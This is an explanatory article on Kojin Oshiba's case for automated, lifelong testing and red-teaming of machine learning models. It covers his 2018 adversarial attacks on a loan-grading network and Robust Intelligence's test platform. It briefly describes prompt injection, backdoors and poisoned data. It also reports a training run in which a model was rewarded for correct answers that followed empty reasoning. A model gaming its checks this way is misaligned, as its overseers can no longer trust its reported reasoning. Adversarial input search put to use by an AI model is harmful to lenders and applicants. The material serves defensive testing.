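# Kojin Oshiba on automated testing and red-teaming of machine learning models

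## Oshiba's argument for testing models throughout their life

Kojin Oshiba is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company that made software for testing machine learning models and protecting them in use. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Reading its code reveals little about how it will handle an unfamiliar case, so the people who rely on it have to test it. Oshiba argues that companies should automate this testing, start it before they adopt a model, and continue it for as long as the model is in use.

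Oshiba entered Harvard in 2014 and graduated in computer science and statistics in 2019, according to a January 2023 profile in Weekly BCN, a Japanese trade newspaper. Oshiba got special permission to take a graduate seminar with the Harvard professor Yaron Singer, and the two began to write papers together, according to Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, published by the company's investor Sequoia Capital. They founded Robust Intelligence in 2019. In the summer of 2024 Singer accepted a $400 million bid from Cisco, the networking company. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* dates the acquisition to August, Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba* to September and SVJP's *Kojin Oshiba* to October, perhaps only because the deal was signed and closed on different dates. Oshiba moved to Cisco and is listed as Director of Engineering, AI, on The Org's organisation-chart page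 *Kojin Oshiba*. The latest dated evidence that Oshiba worked there is from January 2026, when *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) listed Oshiba as a co-author at Cisco's Foundation AI group.

### Terms, with a loan model as the example

Suppose a bank has a model that grades loans from A to G based on the applicant's income, debts and repayment record. This is a predictive model, meaning that it outputs a label, score or forecast rather than free text. Oshiba and Singer attacked a model of this sort in a 2018 paper with colleagues. The bank may also run a language model, which generates text in reply to a written prompt, to answer borrowers' questions.

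A perturbation is a small change to a model's input, made to see whether the output changes. For example, a tester might change the applicant's stated income by fifty dollars and run the loan model again. A model's robustness is how well it keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change slightly or unexpectedly. If *f* is the model, *x* the application and *δ* a change too small to matter to a sensible lender, the bank wants *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every such *δ*. This equation doesn't require the outputs to be correct, so a model that graded everyone C would satisfy it. An adversarial attack is a method of choosing inputs so that a model makes a mistake. Against the loan model, it could be a search for the one *δ*, among perhaps millions, that changes the grade from D to B.

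Problems can also arise over time, even if nobody attacks the model or changes it. If the bank built its model on applications from a boom and a recession follows, the incomes and debts in new applications will differ from those in the old ones. This is data drift, a change over time in the data a model receives, compared with the data it was built on. Robust Intelligence used "stress testing" to mean running a fixed suite of automated tests on a model before its release. Continuous testing means repeating automated checks on the model and its data after release, at set intervals or as data arrive.

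A few more terms come up mostly with language models. Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as an attacker or a user who misuses it, e.g. by trying to get the bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. In algorithmic red-teaming, software generates and scores the attempts, with little or no manual work. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task, as when the bank trains a purchased chatbot on its own loan brochures. An AI firewall is a filter that checks inputs and outputs while the model is in use and blocks unsafe ones.

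### From the "magic black box" to periodic retesting

Oshiba gave the fullest public account of the case in an August 2024 interview, Help Net Security's *AI security 2024*. The argument starts from the research at Harvard, which had convinced Oshiba that "even minute changes can have huge impacts" on a model's output. Companies, however, saw AI as a "magic black box" that would handle whatever they asked once they switched it on. (Oshiba had used nearly the same image with Weekly BCN a year and a half earlier to describe how people thought of AI around 2018.) With this attitude, the bank would treat each grade as a fact about the applicant. If fifty dollars of income can change a grade, the bank is rejecting some people because of trivial differences in income, without knowing which people.

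Singer had arrived at a related concern in a different way. In an example that Warner reports, a navigation app predicts how long each street will take and then computes the fastest route as though the predictions were true, so errors in the predictions carry over into the route. A bank that uses a formula to set interest rates from its loan grades has the same problem. Oshiba told Warner that machine learning models are "glorified algorithms", and that looking for the limits of algorithms therefore amounts to looking for the limits of AI.

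In the Help Net Security interview, Oshiba took his remedy from ordinary computer security, whose early years he thought AI security closely resembled. He said companies should scan the model files they download from public repositories, just as engineers scan open-source software before running it. One danger is the pickle file, a Python format for saving objects to disk, which can contain hidden code that runs when the file is loaded. A bank that downloads a free model for grading loan applicants could therefore infect its own machines just by loading it.

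Vulnerability testing comes next, and Oshiba divided it into static and dynamic kinds. Static testing examines the binaries, the datasets and the model for problems such as backdoors and poisoned data. A backdoor is a hidden trigger. For example, a model might give an A to any application that names a certain employer. Poisoned data are training examples that someone has corrupted on purpose. Dynamic testing means running the model through many scenarios and watching what it does. Oshiba included algorithmic red-teaming in this category. It can expose weaknesses such as vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text so that the model follows them instead of its owner's. The results may decide whether the company builds on that model at all.

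Oshiba argued that testing should then continue "periodically throughout the life of the model", because fine-tuning a language model, even on harmless data, can break its alignment (roughly, its trained tendency to behave as its makers intended) and open new vulnerabilities. Finally, once the application is running, an AI firewall should check its inputs and outputs. Oshiba compared this to a web application firewall, a filter placed in front of a website, and wanted it to work with any model and draw on current knowledge of threats.

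This argument has a gap, because sensitivity to small changes is a good reason to test the loan model before the bank uses it but is not, by itself, a reason to test it again. An unchanged model that passes a fixed set of tests will pass them again, unless its output is partly random. The bank learns something new from a second round only if the model, the data reaching it, the software around it, or the tests have changed. The case for retesting therefore depends on how often such changes happen and how much harm they do, and Oshiba gave no figures for either in the interview.

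Fine-tuning is a good example of a change to the model, because a well-meaning team does it on purpose and the damage appears where the team was not looking. But it is a better argument for retesting after every change than for retesting periodically. A bank that tests at the end of each quarter and fine-tunes its chatbot on 2 April would run an unchecked model for almost three months. Scheduled tests are more useful for changes that nobody at the bank makes or hears about, such as data drift, a vendor's unannounced update to a rented model, or a new method of attack. In the interview, Oshiba remarked that nearly all generative models come from third parties, and that AI agents, systems that act for a user by booking flights and the like, will attract novel attacks. Oshiba did not give either point as a reason for retesting, though both would support it. Robust Intelligence went further in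 its marketing than its co-founder's "periodically" and called its product "Continuous Validation".

Tests become outdated too. Yang and colleagues rebuilt an existing test, in which a model matches published software flaws to categories of weakness, using recent entries to check their model on material it had not seen. The model scored 75.3% on the older test and 70.4% on the new one. The two sets may differ in other ways, so the drop may not be due to age alone, but a team that reran only the older test would have missed the lower score.

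### From outside attackers to staff mistakes

According to Weekly BCN, the founders of Robust Intelligence first expected demand for protection against outside threats, but early customers also asked for monitoring for internal problems. Executives at companies using AI were more worried about errors by their own engineers and data scientists than about attackers. So the company moved to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development, and built a platform for most common types of model, whether they processed images or text.

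Other accounts mostly fit the Weekly BCN version. Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m*, which reported the company's first announced funding, described its product as tools against "malicious attacks on enterprise AI models". Warner reports that JPMorgan Chase turned down an early pilot because one of its engineers saw no current need for such a product, and that the first customer, Expedia, valued the software for quality assurance perhaps even more than for security. The founding story in Robust Intelligence's own *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* begins with data science teams who spend most of their time debugging model failures, and it doesn't mention a wrong first guess about customers. The Weekly BCN version is less flattering to the founders, which is some reason to prefer it.

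The change of customer makes the case for retesting much stronger, because mistakes can happen without an adversary. An engineer at the bank might switch the income field from yearly to monthly figures, or a data supplier might start sending blanks where it used to send zeros. Mistakes like these happen in routine work and can occur during development or years after release, whereas attacks on a loan model may be rare.

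It also weakens the connection to the research on small changes. An adversarial attack searches a great many perturbations for the worst one, while an engineer's mistake is closer to a random one. A model can withstand nearly all random mistakes and still fail against a deliberate search, so showing that attackers can change grades does not show that ordinary errors will. Many ordinary errors are also large. Switching from yearly to monthly income divides the number by twelve, and a sound model should change its grade in response. The bank needs a data check to catch that error, and the model's robustness has little to do with it.

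Oshiba again emphasised attackers once companies began building on language models. In Robust Intelligence's *PYMNTS AI Effect Interview*, an excerpt from a conversation with the news site PYMNTS, Oshiba spoke of "new threat vectors for phishing and for data exfiltration", meaning new ways to trick people into giving up secrets and to take data out of a company. Oshiba said these were appearing even in applications that companies build for internal use. The fine-tuning example from 2024 is still a case of staff error, however, because the team does the damage unintentionally.

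### What Oshiba said companies should check

Most of the problems Oshiba has named in public concern security, but there are hints of a wider list in *Constraining AI Risks*, a summary of an Oshiba talk from SVJP, a US–Japan business network. It covers hallucinations (false statements that a model makes confidently) and harmful uses such as deepfake images. It also gives Oshiba's three steps for dealing with an anomaly: detect it, find out why it is happening, and work out a solution. Software can do much of the detecting, but finding the cause of a run of odd loan grades may take a person who knows that the data supplier changed its format last week.

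Podchaser lists AI security, fairness and interpretability (how far people can understand why a model gave its output) as subjects Oshiba discussed on an episode of the podcast 10AI. For a second episode, it lists the operational risks of AI. Neither listing shows that he recommended testing for bias, and the explicit recommendations come from others at Robust Intelligence. According to the company's report on its first AI Risk Management Summit in Tokyo, Singer sorted AI risks into operational, ethical and security risks and advised companies to automate their checks throughout development and operation. Oshiba gave the closing remarks. The company's product documents include tests for bias and data drift, but neither is among the checks Oshiba named in the interviews.

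| What to check | When | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in downloaded model files | Before use | Oshiba, in Help Net Security |
| Backdoors and poisoned data | Before building on the model | Oshiba, in Help Net Security |
| Responses to adversarial techniques such as prompt injection | Before building on the model, then periodically | Oshiba, in Help Net Security |
| Broken alignment and new vulnerabilities after fine-tuning | Periodically | Oshiba, in Help Net Security |
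| Attacks in inputs; sensitive or toxic material in outputs | While the application runs | Oshiba, in Help Net Security |
| Phishing and data exfiltration through language models | No time given; Oshiba named these as threats | Oshiba to PYMNTS, via Robust Intelligence |
| Operational, ethical and security risks | Through development and operation | Singer, via Robust Intelligence |
| Bias and data drift | Before and after release | The company's product documents |

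### Retesting and automation are separate choices

Singer's advice in Tokyo combined two recommendations, to automate the checks and to continue them throughout the model's life, and Oshiba does much the same in his interview. But a company can follow either one without the other. The bank could run an automated scan of a model file only once, when it downloads the file. It could also have loan officers review and debate fifty graded applications every month, which is continuing review with hardly any automation. Or it could do neither, and hire a human red team for two weeks before launch. The earlier points about fine-tuning, drift and careless edits support the monthly review as much as they support software.

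Oshiba had a commercial interest in linking automated testing with repeated testing, since Robust Intelligence sold testing that was both. The steps in the interview closely follow the company's product line.

Regulators already station examiners inside some of the largest banks to review them continuously. A company could similarly give outside evaluators of its models a desk and lasting access. These evaluators would presumably run plenty of their own software, but being in the building would also let them ask an engineer why a test is no longer in the suite, or read a memo that nobody thought to run through a scanner.

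Oshiba gave coverage as a separate reason for automation. Algorithmic red-teaming can simulate "a diverse and extensive set of adversarial techniques" without manual testing. If the bank runs 500 test cases on each of 20 models every month, that makes 120,000 runs a year. At five minutes a run, doing this by hand would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time. So a bank that has decided on frequent retesting has a strong reason to automate every check it can write down in advance, but automating those checks doesn't show whether they are the ones that matter.

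The report that Oshiba co-wrote at Cisco shows how an automatic check can miss a failure. Yang and colleagues were training a language model for cybersecurity work, using a program that rewarded the model whenever its final answer was right. The model was also supposed to write out its reasoning first, but the program checked only the answer. It therefore kept rewarding the model for correct answers that followed empty or nonsensical reasoning, sometimes as short as a single word. The researchers noticed and added an automatic penalty for reasoning that was missing, too short or repetitive. This happened during training, but tests run before release can miss failures in the same way, by scoring only what their writers thought to score. Once someone has spotted a new kind of failure, software can look for it in every later version.

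## The loan-grade experiment and academic robustness research

Oshiba's 2024 remark that tiny changes can have huge effects goes back to research at Harvard, most relevantly a short workshop paper about loans. *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar et al., 2018) measured how far someone would have to alter a loan application before a neural network graded it differently. Oshiba, Suproteem Sarkar and Daniel Giebisch shared equal credit, and Singer was the fourth author. They knew of no earlier study of adversarial attacks and defences for deep learning in financial services.

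### A stand-in for LendingClub's model

The data came from LendingClub, an online platform that arranged loans between individuals and graded each applicant from A to G. An A meant an interest rate of 5% to 8%, and a G meant 25% to 29%. Moving one grade could change the rate by two to five percentage points, or roughly $300 to $750 in the first year of a $15,000 loan, so applicants had a reason to slightly misreport their figures.

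The team used 421,095 applications from 2015. They had no access to LendingClub's own grading model, so they trained a neural network (a model made of layers of simple calculations, with settings learned from data) to imitate it. The network took in 44 continuous features, such as the applicant's credit score and debt-to-income ratio, and six discrete ones, such as the applicant's state. It passed these through two layers of 100 and 60 units and produced a probability for each of the seven grades. On test applications, the network's grade matched LendingClub's 94.46% of the time. A "correct" grade therefore means the one LendingClub gave, whether or not the borrower went on to repay.

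### How the attacks worked

The attacks changed only the 44 continuous features, which the team first rescaled so that a step of a given size meant a comparable change in each. The simplest of the standard attacks they borrowed is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right grade a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each feature, whether raising that feature would push the loss up or down, and how steeply. FGSM ignores the steepness and moves every feature by the same small amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss:

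*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the application, *y* its correct grade, *θ* the network's internal settings and *L* the loss. If incomes have a standard deviation of $60,000 and *ε* is 0.01 standard deviations, FGSM changes the stated income by $600 and, at the same time, changes each of the other 43 features by 0.01 of its own standard deviation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. It uses the gradient's size as well as its sign, so it barely changes features that have little effect. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the features that most increase the likelihood of a chosen wrong grade. All three attacks need the gradient and therefore the network's internal settings, which a borrower would not have.

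The team designed the Max Salience Attack (MSA) to imitate an attacker with fewer resources. They raised or lowered one feature at a time by a fixed percentage, found which feature caused the most misclassifications, and then altered only that feature (1-MSA) or the best two (2-MSA). The best single feature was the loan-to-income ratio. An applicant who earns $58,600, asks for $15,000 and rounds the income up to $60,000 lowers this ratio by 2.3%. 1-MSA performed quite well despite its limits, and 2-MSA did significantly better. The attack needs no gradients, but finding the right feature takes many trial runs, and a real applicant would have to guess. Rounding the income would also change the debt-to-income ratio, which 1-MSA left unchanged.

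In the main result, changing each feature by an average of 1.3% made the network misclassify 95% of inputs. This is partly because small changes add up when they all push in the harmful direction. If a score is the sum of 44 equally important features and an attacker moves each one by *ε* in the harmful direction, the score shifts by 44*ε*. If the changes point in random directions, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is √44 × *ε*, or about 6.6*ε*. A neural network is more complicated than a sum, but it often behaves roughly like one for very small changes. None of the team's attacks was random noise, so the 95% is not an error rate for ordinary mistakes in the data.

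The figure counts any wrong grade, so it doesn't measure the share of applicants who could have got a cheaper loan either. The FGSM formula moves predictions away from the correct grade, but not specifically toward a better one. In the example the team printed, changes of up to 4% to three inputs moved an applicant from A to B, which would have cost the applicant money. The team also tested on perturbed training examples instead of new applications. This probably didn't inflate the figure, because networks tend to do better on examples they have trained on, but a test on new applications would have been cleaner.

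### Training against the worst attack

For the defence, the team borrowed an algorithm that Singer had developed with others. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, had tried it on images of handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion, where it clearly beat training for average performance. Applied to loans, it works like this:

1. Make six versions of the training data: one unaltered, and one for each of FGSM, PGD, JSMA, 1-MSA and 2-MSA. Give them equal weight.
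2. Train a network on the weighted mixture.
3. Measure the network's loss on each version and add it to a running total for that version.
4. Set each version's new weight in proportion to exp(*η* × its total), where *η* controls how fast the weights move.
5. Train another network on the new mixture, repeat for *T* rounds, and average the outputs of all *T* networks.

For six versions and ten rounds, the theoretically recommended *η* is about 0.3. If the first network has a loss of 1.0 on the FGSM version and 0.2 on the unaltered one, the FGSM version gets 1.27 times as much weight in the second round. If that gap lasted nine rounds, the FGSM version would get 8.6 times as much. The algorithm treats training as a game in which the bank picks a network and an opponent picks the perturbation that hurts it most. A network trained against a single attack loses this game because the opponent switches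 to another attack.

Over ten rounds, the loss on the worst perturbation fell from 1.0 to 0.6, and accuracy on it rose from 50% to 70%. For comparison, the team trained a network with the six weights held equal. A 20-point gain is large, but the improved model still misgraded three in ten applications under the hardest attack, even though it had trained on that attack.

### What the error bound promises

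Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly the averaged model can do. Let *m* be the number of versions, and let *τ* be the lowest worst-case loss that any single network of the chosen type could reach. The averaged model's worst-case loss is then at most

*ατ* + √(2 log(*m*)/*T*)

where *α* measures how close ordinary training comes to the best possible network, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With *m* = 6 and *T* = 10, log(6) is about 1.79, so the second term is √(3.58/10), or about 0.6.

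The theorem assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, and on that scale 0.6 is a very loose margin. Even if a perfect network existed and training could find it, the bound would only promise a worst-case loss of 0.6 or less. If *ατ* is 0.4 or more, the bound reaches 1 and promises nothing, since no loss can be higher than 1 anyway. Cutting the margin to 0.1 would take 359 rounds of training. (The measured loss also ended at 0.6, but that is a coincidence.)

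The scale of the loss is also a problem. The team reported a loss of 1.0 at 50% accuracy, so it can't be a plain error rate, which would be 0.5. If they used cross-entropy, the usual loss for such networks and the one Chen and colleagues used for digits, it has no upper limit, and the theorem applies only after someone caps or rescales it. Nobody knows *α* for a neural network, and both papers assume that training does well enough. So the evidence for the defence is the measured rise in accuracy from 50% to 70%, and the theorem adds almost nothing at ten rounds. The theorem also covers only the six listed versions, not a seventh kind of attack.

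### Later attacks on LendingClub data

Because the network was only a proxy, the results don't show that anyone could have fooled LendingClub's real system. The team also didn't settle which features an applicant could change, or how hard those changes would be. For example, an applicant can misstate their income but can't edit a credit score that the lender gets from elsewhere.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) examined which changes are possible. Their benchmark includes 1.2 million LendingClub applications with rules about how the features must fit together, because a lender's checks could catch an application whose numbers contradict each other. Attacks that obeyed the rules still cut one type of network's accuracy from 68.3% to zero, while another type with nearly the same ordinary accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 53.6%. Among models with standard training, the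 researchers found no relation between resistance to attacks that broke the rules and resistance to attacks that obeyed them. A bank choosing between two models therefore couldn't rely on a test like the 2018 one, which had no such rules.

Newer kinds of model are also vulnerable. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two models that are pretrained on synthetic tables and make predictions from examples supplied with each query. On the same credit data, the models' accuracy under attack was 8.5% and 10.2%. The attacker had full access to the model and a generous limit on the size of the changes.

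The closest follow-up to the 2018 paper found milder damage. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) predicted whether LendingClub borrowers would repay, and allowed attacks to change only six features that an applicant could plausibly misstate, including income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan. They measured how likely a model was to rank a random repaid loan above a random default. For their transformer, a more elaborate neural network, this probability fell from 0.905 to 0.856 under the most damaging gradient-based attack. The share of actual defaults the model caught fell further, from 76% to 51%, which matters because lenders lose money on defaults.

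Niewzwaag and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with figures like the 2018 defence's. After training on FGSM examples, the transformer scored 0.980 on FGSM-altered applications and 0.901 on unaltered ones, even though an attack shouldn't make prediction easier. The researchers attribute this to FGSM shifting the figures by a fixed amount, which the model had learned to recognise as a sign of a default. Against cruder corruption, which pushes some values to their extremes, the same model scored 0.858, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.864. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more balanced results, which supports the 2018 team's decision to train on several at once.

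A defence may also reduce accuracy on honest applications. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2022) that when classes are bell-shaped and one is larger than the other, no classifier can be best on both unaltered and attacked inputs. Loan data are also unbalanced, because most borrowers repay. In practice, any loss may be small. The transformer's accuracy on unaltered applications was 82.5% with mixed training and 82.4% without it.

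### Academic research and product testing

Companies usually buy testing software to find out whether their own models are fit to release. *Automated Testing of AI Models* (Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2021) describes an early industrial example, IBM's AITEST. The user connects a model, supplies sample data, chooses properties to test and sets thresholds. The tool then generates test cases and reports which passed. Robust Intelligence sold a similar test suite.

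Academic work on robustness mostly assumes an intelligent attacker, often one who can read the model's gradients. There is little sign of such attackers in network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade detection. Lending fraud may be different, but the 2018 team offered no evidence of actual attacks there either. Product tests give more room to accidents such as noise and distortion. Haldar and colleagues tested both accidents and attacks on a digit-reading model that was 99.8% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy stayed between 91% and 98% under eleven ordinary transformations, such as fog and rotation, but dropped to 10% under a deliberate search for harmful changes.

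That search used only the model's answers to queries, so hiding the gradients would not have stopped it. AITEST also relies only on a model's answers, so it can test a model without knowing how it works inside. This suits a bank that rents its model from a vendor, but testing may take a great many queries, and vendors often charge for each one.

*Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LaZ, a tool that skips unnecessary model queries during testing. LaZ tests rules that the user writes. For example, if the model approves a loan at a salary of $50,000, it must also approve the same person at $55,000. Checking this rule can take two queries, but if the model rejects the person at $50,000, the rule can't be broken, so LaZ skips the second query. It also tries different orders of queries early on and keeps the fastest. Across 32 rules for seven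 models, LaZ found the same number of bugs as its predecessor and ran a median of 33% more tests in the same time.

LaZ can find a person who would lose a loan because of a raise, but it can't prove that no such person exists. Academic research offers stronger guarantees, though they cover less than their names suggest. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input, up to a certain size, will alter the model's output. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate doesn't show that the output was right, or that nobody had already tampered with the input.

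Without a proof, a tester has to rely on the strength of the attack, which can depend on whose code the tester runs. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on image models by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One refinement of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A company that installed the weaker version could unknowingly pass a fragile model. Any product test that uses academic attacks has this problem, and a buyer can't detect it from a pass mark alone.

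Products cover more kinds of failure than the 2018 paper, which studied one kind in one kind of model. AITEST checks robustness, fairness, and whether a simple decision tree can reproduce a model's decisions. It also handles text, images and speech. The salary rule shows what a narrow focus on robustness can miss. A $5,000 raise may be too large to count as a small perturbation, and a better grade after the raise would be reasonable. The fault is a worse grade, which a test that only checks whether the grade stays the same doesn't distinguish from a better one.

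Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, argue that calling a model robust means little without specifying which changes it should withstand and how much loss of performance is acceptable. The EU's AI Act leaves much of this to the lender. It treats credit scoring as high-risk and requires such systems to be robust, but, as *Auto-ART* (2026) notes, it does not specify how to evaluate them. *Auto-ART*'s review of robustness research also found evidence against treating a fixed set of tests as a measure of safety and against using average results to estimate worst-case performance.

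## How the platform tested predictive models

Robust Intelligence's platform offered hundreds of ready-made tests, with default pass thresholds, for models that work on tables, text or images. The company divided the risks it tested for into three kinds. Operational risk is poor performance, for example after a change in the data. Ethical risk is behaviour that breaks laws or norms, such as bias. Security risk is exposure to attackers who want to fool a model, steal it or extract its data.

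### What the customer supplied

To test its loan model, a bank had to supply a reference set of clean training data and an evaluation set, which was kept out of training and resembled the data the model would receive in use. The bank could add the model's predictions and the labels, which were the true answers, such as whether each borrower repaid. It could also connect the model through a short Python function that took a loan application and returned a prediction. The platform didn't need access to the model's internal workings, so it could test models built with any software.

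These choices determined which tests could run, according to Robust Intelligence's *RIME overview*, which uses an older name for the platform. With access to the model, the software could alter an application and check whether the prediction changed. With only stored predictions, it used statistical methods to approximate most of these tests. Without labels, it couldn't measure accuracy, but it could still check the data for errors and look for shifts in the data and predictions.

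Tests produced severity scores, which combined a fault's effect on the model with how common the fault was. Suppose the loan model's accuracy falls from 94% to 60% when income is blank, but only one application in a thousand has a blank income. The fault lowers overall accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points, so it might rank below a milder fault that affects half the applicants. If a measurement crossed its threshold, the test failed with either a warning or an alert.

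### Altered inputs

The platform had two tests for a routine mistake in which a data supplier starts sending blanks instead of zeros. Null Check looked for blanks that had already arrived. It took the columns that had no blanks in the reference set, counted the evaluation rows with blanks in those columns, and compared the model's performance on those rows with its performance on the rest. Null Substitution put blanks into clean applications and ran the model again, so the bank could learn how blanks would affect its model before any supplier made the mistake.

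Other tests in this family inserted numbers outside the usual range, text in place of numbers, or categories new to the model. One changed capitalisation, because a model may treat "Ohio" and "OHIO" as different states. For text models, many tests altered 5% of the words in each input, for example by adding common typing errors. For image models, tests added blur, rain or snow.

### Weak groups and biased decisions

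A model can have high overall accuracy but work badly for one group. Suppose a tenth of applicants are self-employed, and the model grades 76% of them correctly and 96% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 76% + 0.9 × 96% = 94%. The overall accuracy test compared accuracy on the evaluation set with accuracy on the reference set, so it would show no change if both sets had this pattern.

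The subset accuracy test would find the problem. It split the evaluation set by one feature at a time, using categories for features such as employment type and ranges for numbers such as income. It then compared accuracy on the worst group with accuracy on the whole dataset, here 76% against 94%. But if the model failed only on self-employed applicants under 25, splitting by age or employment type alone would show a smaller gap. The platform tested combinations of two features only for protected features such as race and sex.

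Demographic parity was one of the main tests for bias. It divided the share of each group's members who got a positive prediction by the share in the group with the highest share. For example, if a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 45/60 = 0.75. The default threshold was 0.8, which comes from the "four-fifths rule", a US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. Robust Intelligence's technical reference, *RIME Tests*, also lists cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.6 for more severe cases.

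Deleting the column for sex wouldn't necessarily make the loan model neutral, because other columns may reveal the same information. The platform also trained a simple model to predict each protected feature from the unprotected ones. If the simple model predicted a protected feature accurately, the bank's model might be relying on that feature indirectly.

### Data drift

To measure drift in labels and predictions, the platform used the population stability index (PSI). If *r* is a category's share of the reference set and *e* is its share of the evaluation set, then

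PSI = Σ (*e* − *r*) × ln(*e*/*r*)

where the sum covers all categories. As an illustration, suppose 50% of a bank's applicants used to have low incomes, 30% middle incomes and 20% high incomes, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The low band contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6), or about 0.10. The middle band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes 0.2 × ln(2), or about 0.14. The total is about 0.24.

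The platform's default cut-offs for label drift were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so 0.24 would count as the mildest level of drift. But income is an input, and Robust Intelligence listed other measures for numeric inputs. A bank could get a pass or a failure for the same shift, depending on which measure it chose. For the same three bands, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.12, above its default threshold of 0.1, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.03, below its threshold of 0.05. By default the software sorted values into 100 bins instead of three, so real figures would differ.

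A model may perform just as well after its inputs drift. The loan model, for example, may grade high earners as well as low earners. The platform therefore also estimated how much the drift in each input affected performance, and used this estimate in the severity score. Even harmless drift can be a sign of a mistake. If an engineer switched the income field from yearly to monthly figures, many of the new values would still fall within the normal range, but a drift test would probably detect that nearly all incomes had dropped at once.

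### Attacks

Because the platform treated the model as a black box, it couldn't directly run gradient-based attacks like those in the 2018 paper. One attack it used instead was HopSkipJump, published in 2019, which needs only the model's final answers. The attack starts with an application for which the model already gives a different answer than it gives for the target application, and moves it toward the target until the answer is about to change. There it tries many small random changes and uses the model's answers to estimate where the boundary between the two answers lies. It repeats these steps to find applications that are closer to the target but still get the wrong answer. The platform attacked a sample of inputs this way and measured the model's performance on the altered versions.

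Another test, Bounded Multi-Feature Changes, more closely resembled the loan experiment. It searched for small changes that pushed a prediction away from the true label. By default it could alter up to three numeric features per application, each by up to 1% of that feature's range. If incomes in the data ran from zero to $500,000, it could change an income by up to $5,000. The test gave a warning if the average change in the prediction was too large.

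The default sample was only ten rows. If 10% of applications were fragile, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 35% of the time. Averaging can also hide a serious failure. If the attack raised one applicant's predicted risk by 0.5 and left the other nine unchanged, the average change would be only 0.05. A bank could use a larger sample, but that would require more queries to the model. Passing the test with the default settings is weak evidence that the loan model could withstand a determined applicant.

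### Alerts, causes and model cards

After release, a monitor tracked each test over time. When a test failed, the monitor opened an event, a record of the period when the model or its data looked abnormal. Customers could get alerts about these events by email, including as a daily digest.

The company also advertised automated root-cause analysis, which linked a fall in performance to other tests failing at the same time. If the loan model's accuracy fell in the week that blank incomes appeared, the platform would show the two together. This is a useful lead, but the two may be unrelated. Robust Intelligence's *Continuous Testing Feedback and Observability* describes the output as context about drift that "may have contributed" to the problem. The company was less careful in one version of its introduction, where it wrote that a failed drift test would create an event indicating that the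 model's performance had declined, which drift alone can't establish.

Customers could also download model cards, which were automatically generated reports of the test results, to show to managers or regulators. Robust Intelligence's *RIME model testing* matches the tests to several sets of rules, including SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of models. Some of the matches are unconvincing. Under SR 11-7, the people who validate a model should have no stake in whether it passes. The company wrote that its compliance tests fulfil this, but a team that tests its own model has a stake in the result whatever software it uses.

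### What "continuous" meant

In version 0.20 of Robust Intelligence's *RIME overview*, Continuous Testing ran after the model made its predictions. The customer uploaded logs of those predictions and could automate the uploads at regular intervals. The AI Firewall, a separate product, acted before the model made its prediction and could block data points or replace bad values. Continuous Testing may have grown out of the firewall, since Robust Intelligence's *RIME v18 Release Note* renamed a firewall command "start_continuous_test".

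Later versions made the schedule more explicit:

| Version | Testing after release |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | Continuous Testing repeats the stress-testing framework on new data |
| Soon after 2.1 | Continuous Tests run on a schedule; performance and custom tests move to a separate section, Monitors |
| 2.6 | Scheduled stress tests arrive, and the company recommends them over scheduled continuous tests |
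| 2.10.3 | Scheduled Stress Testing runs at intervals such as hourly, daily or weekly; Monitors depend on the customer's licence |

Continuous Testing had always used the stress-testing framework, so the move to Scheduled Stress Testing was a smaller change than it sounds. Robust Intelligence introduced the new schedules in its *Release Notes* for version 2.6 and kept supporting the old ones.

The earlier change, made soon after version 2.1, may have mattered more. Robust Intelligence stopped counting model performance when it calculated the risk severity shown in Continuous Test results. A bank that looked only at this rating could miss a fall in accuracy, which now appeared under Monitors.

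Hourly tests would catch a broken income field sooner than weekly ones, but they wouldn't reveal any earlier whether borrowers repay.

### Where a test suite breaks down

Repayment labels can arrive especially late, because the outcome of a three-year loan may stay unknown for three years. Meanwhile, the platform could estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, using average thresholded confidence. Suppose the loan model is right on 94% of the reference set. The method finds the confidence level that 6% of reference cases fall below, say 0.7. If 15% of new cases fall below 0.7, it estimates that accuracy has dropped to 85%. This works only if the model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. In a recession, applicants with the same figures as before may default more often, but the model would give the same predictions with the same confidence, so the estimate wouldn't change.

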